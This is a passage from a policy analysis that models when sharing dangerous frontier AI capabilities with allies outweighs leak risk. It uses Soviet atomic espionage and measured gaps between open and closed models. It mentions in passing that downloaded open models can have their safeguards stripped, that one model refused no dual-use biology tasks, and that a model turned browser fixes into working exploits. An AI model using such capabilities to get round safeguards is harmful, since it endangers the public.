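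The secret might also leak at home, so only the additional loss from sharing it with the ally counts. If the risk of a leak at home is also 0.01 a month, sharing a five-year secret shortens its expected life by about 10 months, instead of 14.9. For a six-month secret, the home risk makes almost no difference.

### How much time spies saved the Soviet Union

The atomic bomb is the best-studied case of leaks shortening a technical lead. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress, estimated that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least that far ahead if its scientists had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. The staff's list of spies included Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled east in 1950, although they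 could only speculate about whether he had spied before then, and it left out Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer.

According to *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), a summary of the historian David Holloway's book, Soviet scientists could probably have finished an atomic bomb in 1951 or 1952 without information from spies. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, so spying probably saved it between 18 months and three years.

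The Soviet Union had secrets for much longer than that, but could not use them at once. In October 1941 it received a British report that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), because German troops were advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still had to check everything, according to The New York Review of Books, because they could not be sure he was right.

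Materials delayed the Soviet atomic bomb project more than ideas did. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Technical problems then shut the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year.

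The formula assumes that an adversary can use a secret as soon as it leaks. That is nearly true of model weights, but the assumption exaggerates the harm from leaked know-how. Fuchs's description reached Moscow six or seven years before the Soviet Union might have succeeded alone, but it saved at most about three years. A more accurate estimate for a method caps the adversary's gain at the time the method saves. With a two-year lead, an m of 0.01 and a method that saves at most three months, the expected gain is 0.6 months with the cap and 2.7 months without it.

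### Guessing the length of a lead

A government has to estimate T before it decides whether to share, and American officials estimated it badly. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, which ranged from two years to twenty. General Leslie Groves gave three different ranges over three months in 1945, ending with 15 to 20 years. In its first estimate, made in October 1946 and quoted in a CIA history, American intelligence predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date.

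People with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer lead over the Soviet Union. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he did not expect the ruined Soviet economy to overcome the shortage. He underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin would divert labour and money to the bomb. Forecasters also meant different things by "having a bomb", such as a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. AI forecasters need to specify which milestone they mean, because a rival may have a capability in its laboratory long before criminals can download it.

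Overestimating the lead makes sharing look more dangerous than it is. With an m of 0.01 and a 20-year lead, sharing would be worth the risk only if its monthly benefit were at least 62% of the monthly harm. With a lead of six and a half years, roughly what Holloway's dates imply, the

threshold falls to 31%.

Uncertainty about how long a lead will last also raises the expected early possession, because doubling the lead more than doubles early possession. If officials think a lead is equally likely to last 6 or 18 months, the expected early possession is 0.85 months, compared with 0.69 months if they knew the lead would last 12.

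### The gap between closed and open models

For AI, researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model has a capability, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, so this lag is a reasonable first estimate of T for keeping the capability away from criminals.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders.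 AISI also did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar comparison from October, using a cybersecurity version of the group's index of AI capabilities. The best open model then was GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general ability by finding the first public closed model to reach the best open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched Claude Fable 5.1.

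Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 sets of test questions and separated public sets from private ones. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones, so the private sets are probably a better guide to real ability.

| Measurement | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
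| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public questions | General | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private questions | General | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The two cybersecurity results from 2026 come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap grew between July and October. The gap also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

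All these gaps start at a closed model's public release. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a secret about an unreleased model could last longer than the table suggests. But a hostile government may have private models too, which would make the lead over that government shorter than the lead over criminals. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, says it is quite possible that Chinese developers have very good models that nobody outside has seen.

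In June 2026 the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the agencies to believe that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and he agrees. That may be true over a year or two, but six months is long enough to fix a lot of software. Having only a short lead is a weak reason to abandon controls altogether, but it does mean vetted allies should get access quickly.

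### Where the formula misleads

Some leaks do the same harm whether they come early or late. A thief with a hacking model can copy a hospital's patient records in a day, and the records stay stolen after everyone else has such a model. If every leak does a fixed amount of damage F, the expected damage is F × (1 − exp(−mT)), or roughly FmT when mT is small. The benefit bT is also proportional to T, so a short lead no longer favours sharing. Sharing is worth the risk if b is greater than mF.

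Defenders may also need longer than the lead, T, to repair their systems. Suppose repairs take ten months and the lead is six. An ally that starts when the capability becomes public is exposed for ten months, while one given access from the beginning is exposed for four. Sharing saves that ally six months of exposure, even though it can't finish repairs in time. An ally that needs only three months for repairs saves three, so slow defenders have more reason to start early.

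However, fixing a software flaw can also reveal it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. For any flaw repaired this way, the lead may end when the developer publishes the fix, well before an open model could have found the flaw unaided.

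A leak can end the lead for everyone, for example if a thief posts the weights online. Criminals then have the capability too, which raises h. If the allies also lose their remaining benefit, they can expect to benefit for only about 45 months of a five-year lead, and the monthly benefit needed rises from 25% of the harm to 33%. With a six-month lead, the benefit needed stays at about 3%.

A partner can misuse the capability from the first day, even if nothing leaks. If there is a 5% chance that it will, the expected misuse is 0.3 months over a six-month lead and 3 months over a five-year lead. The corresponding leak risks in the table are 0.18 months and 14.9 months. The supplier should therefore worry more about the partner's intentions when the lead is short, and more about its ability to keep secrets when the lead is long.

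### A model that finds software flaws

Hosted access to a model like Mythos is the easiest of the four cases. The measured cybersecurity gap is about six months, and Anthropic expected a lead of 6 to 12 months when it expanded Glasswing. When m is 0.01, sharing is worthwhile if the monthly benefit to allied defenders is at least 3% to 6% of the monthly harm an intruder could do. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in about four months, so the benefit is probably well above that threshold.

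The expected early possession should be shorter in practice, because the supplier can shut an intruder out. If it does so within a month of each leak, the expected time over a six-month lead falls from 0.18 months to about 0.05.

Delay matters a lot when a lead lasts only six months. The shutdown in June used up about a tenth of that time, and ENISA's wait of almost three months for Mythos 5 used up nearly half.

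The main doubt is whether open models will catch up with Mythos as quickly as they caught up with earlier models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed, and AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not predict when open models will match them. If they take two years, the benefit needed to justify sharing rises to 11% of the harm. Hosted access for well-chosen defenders might still provide that much benefit.

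### A biological design ability

If a model can design a more dangerous virus, the lead may again be short. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the biology tasks that could be used for both medicine and weapons. But these tasks may be much easier than designing a working virus, so the results are weak evidence of how long the lead in virus design would last.

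A short lead helps less here, because a pandemic that starts during the lead does not stop when the lead ends. If each month of early possession carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion, h is $1 billion a month. With a six-month lead and an m of 0.01, the allies would then need to gain about $29 million a month from the ability. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they would need $290 million a month. Nobody can estimate that chance to within a factor of ten, so the formula cannot determine whether sharing is worth the risk.

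The number to look at is b, which is low for almost every ally because few defenders need to design dangerous viruses. A health ministry can get most of the benefit from learning which kind of pathogen to prepare for, and a supplier could let a vaccine laboratory submit a specific problem and receive a checked answer. Either would be better than giving allies the design ability itself. If an open model already had the ability, T would be zero and withholding it from allies would protect nobody.

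### A training method

The lead time for a training method is harder to measure. Raschka's three-month gap suggests that other developers soon find good enough methods, but they may reach the same score with different methods, and a particular trick could stay secret for years.

The Soviet record suggests that a leaked method helps a rival only to the extent that a lack of ideas was holding it back. A rival short of advanced chips may gain little from a better method, unless the method reduces the number of chips it needs. A stolen idea may also be wrong. Fuchs reported on an early American meeting about the hydrogen bomb, but the ideas discussed there were misleading, and Soviet scientists developed their own design.

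However, a method that improves one model may improve every later one, so the rival's gain can continue after others have discovered the method. The benefit b is close to zero for an ally without a frontier developer but could be large for an ally with one. Sharing makes most sense if that ally would probably find the method within months anyway.

### A warning without details

A public warning reaches adversaries on the first day, so they have the hint for the whole lead. The harm and the benefit both grow in proportion to the length of the lead, T, so T doesn't affect whether to publish. A warning is worth publishing if a month of preparation helps defenders more than a month with the hint helps attackers.

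The hint may also shorten the lead, because rivals learn where to look. Suppose an attack on some widely used cryptography would reach adversaries in 12 months, a warning cuts this to 8, and replacing the cryptography takes four years. Four years is realistic, since Matishak and Martin report that an American order from June 2026 gives organisations until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 for digital signatures. The order gives government agencies until 2035 to finish.

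Without a warning, an operator starts when the attack arrives in month 12 and finishes in month 60, so it is exposed for 48 months. With a warning, the attack arrives in month 8. An operator that acts on the warning finishes in month 48 and is exposed for 40 months, while one that ignores it still finishes in month 60 and is exposed for 52. The warning therefore cuts exposure by eight months for operators that act and adds four for those that don't, so if all their systems matter equally, it reduces total exposure when more than a third of them act.

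The true lead may be much shorter than 12 months, since Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately. A shorter lead leaves less time to prepare, but it also limits how much time adversaries can save by using the hint. A supplier can make sharing more likely to be worth the risk by first warning allied governments and operators that are ready to begin work, because they gain most of the preparation time while fewer adversaries learn where to look.
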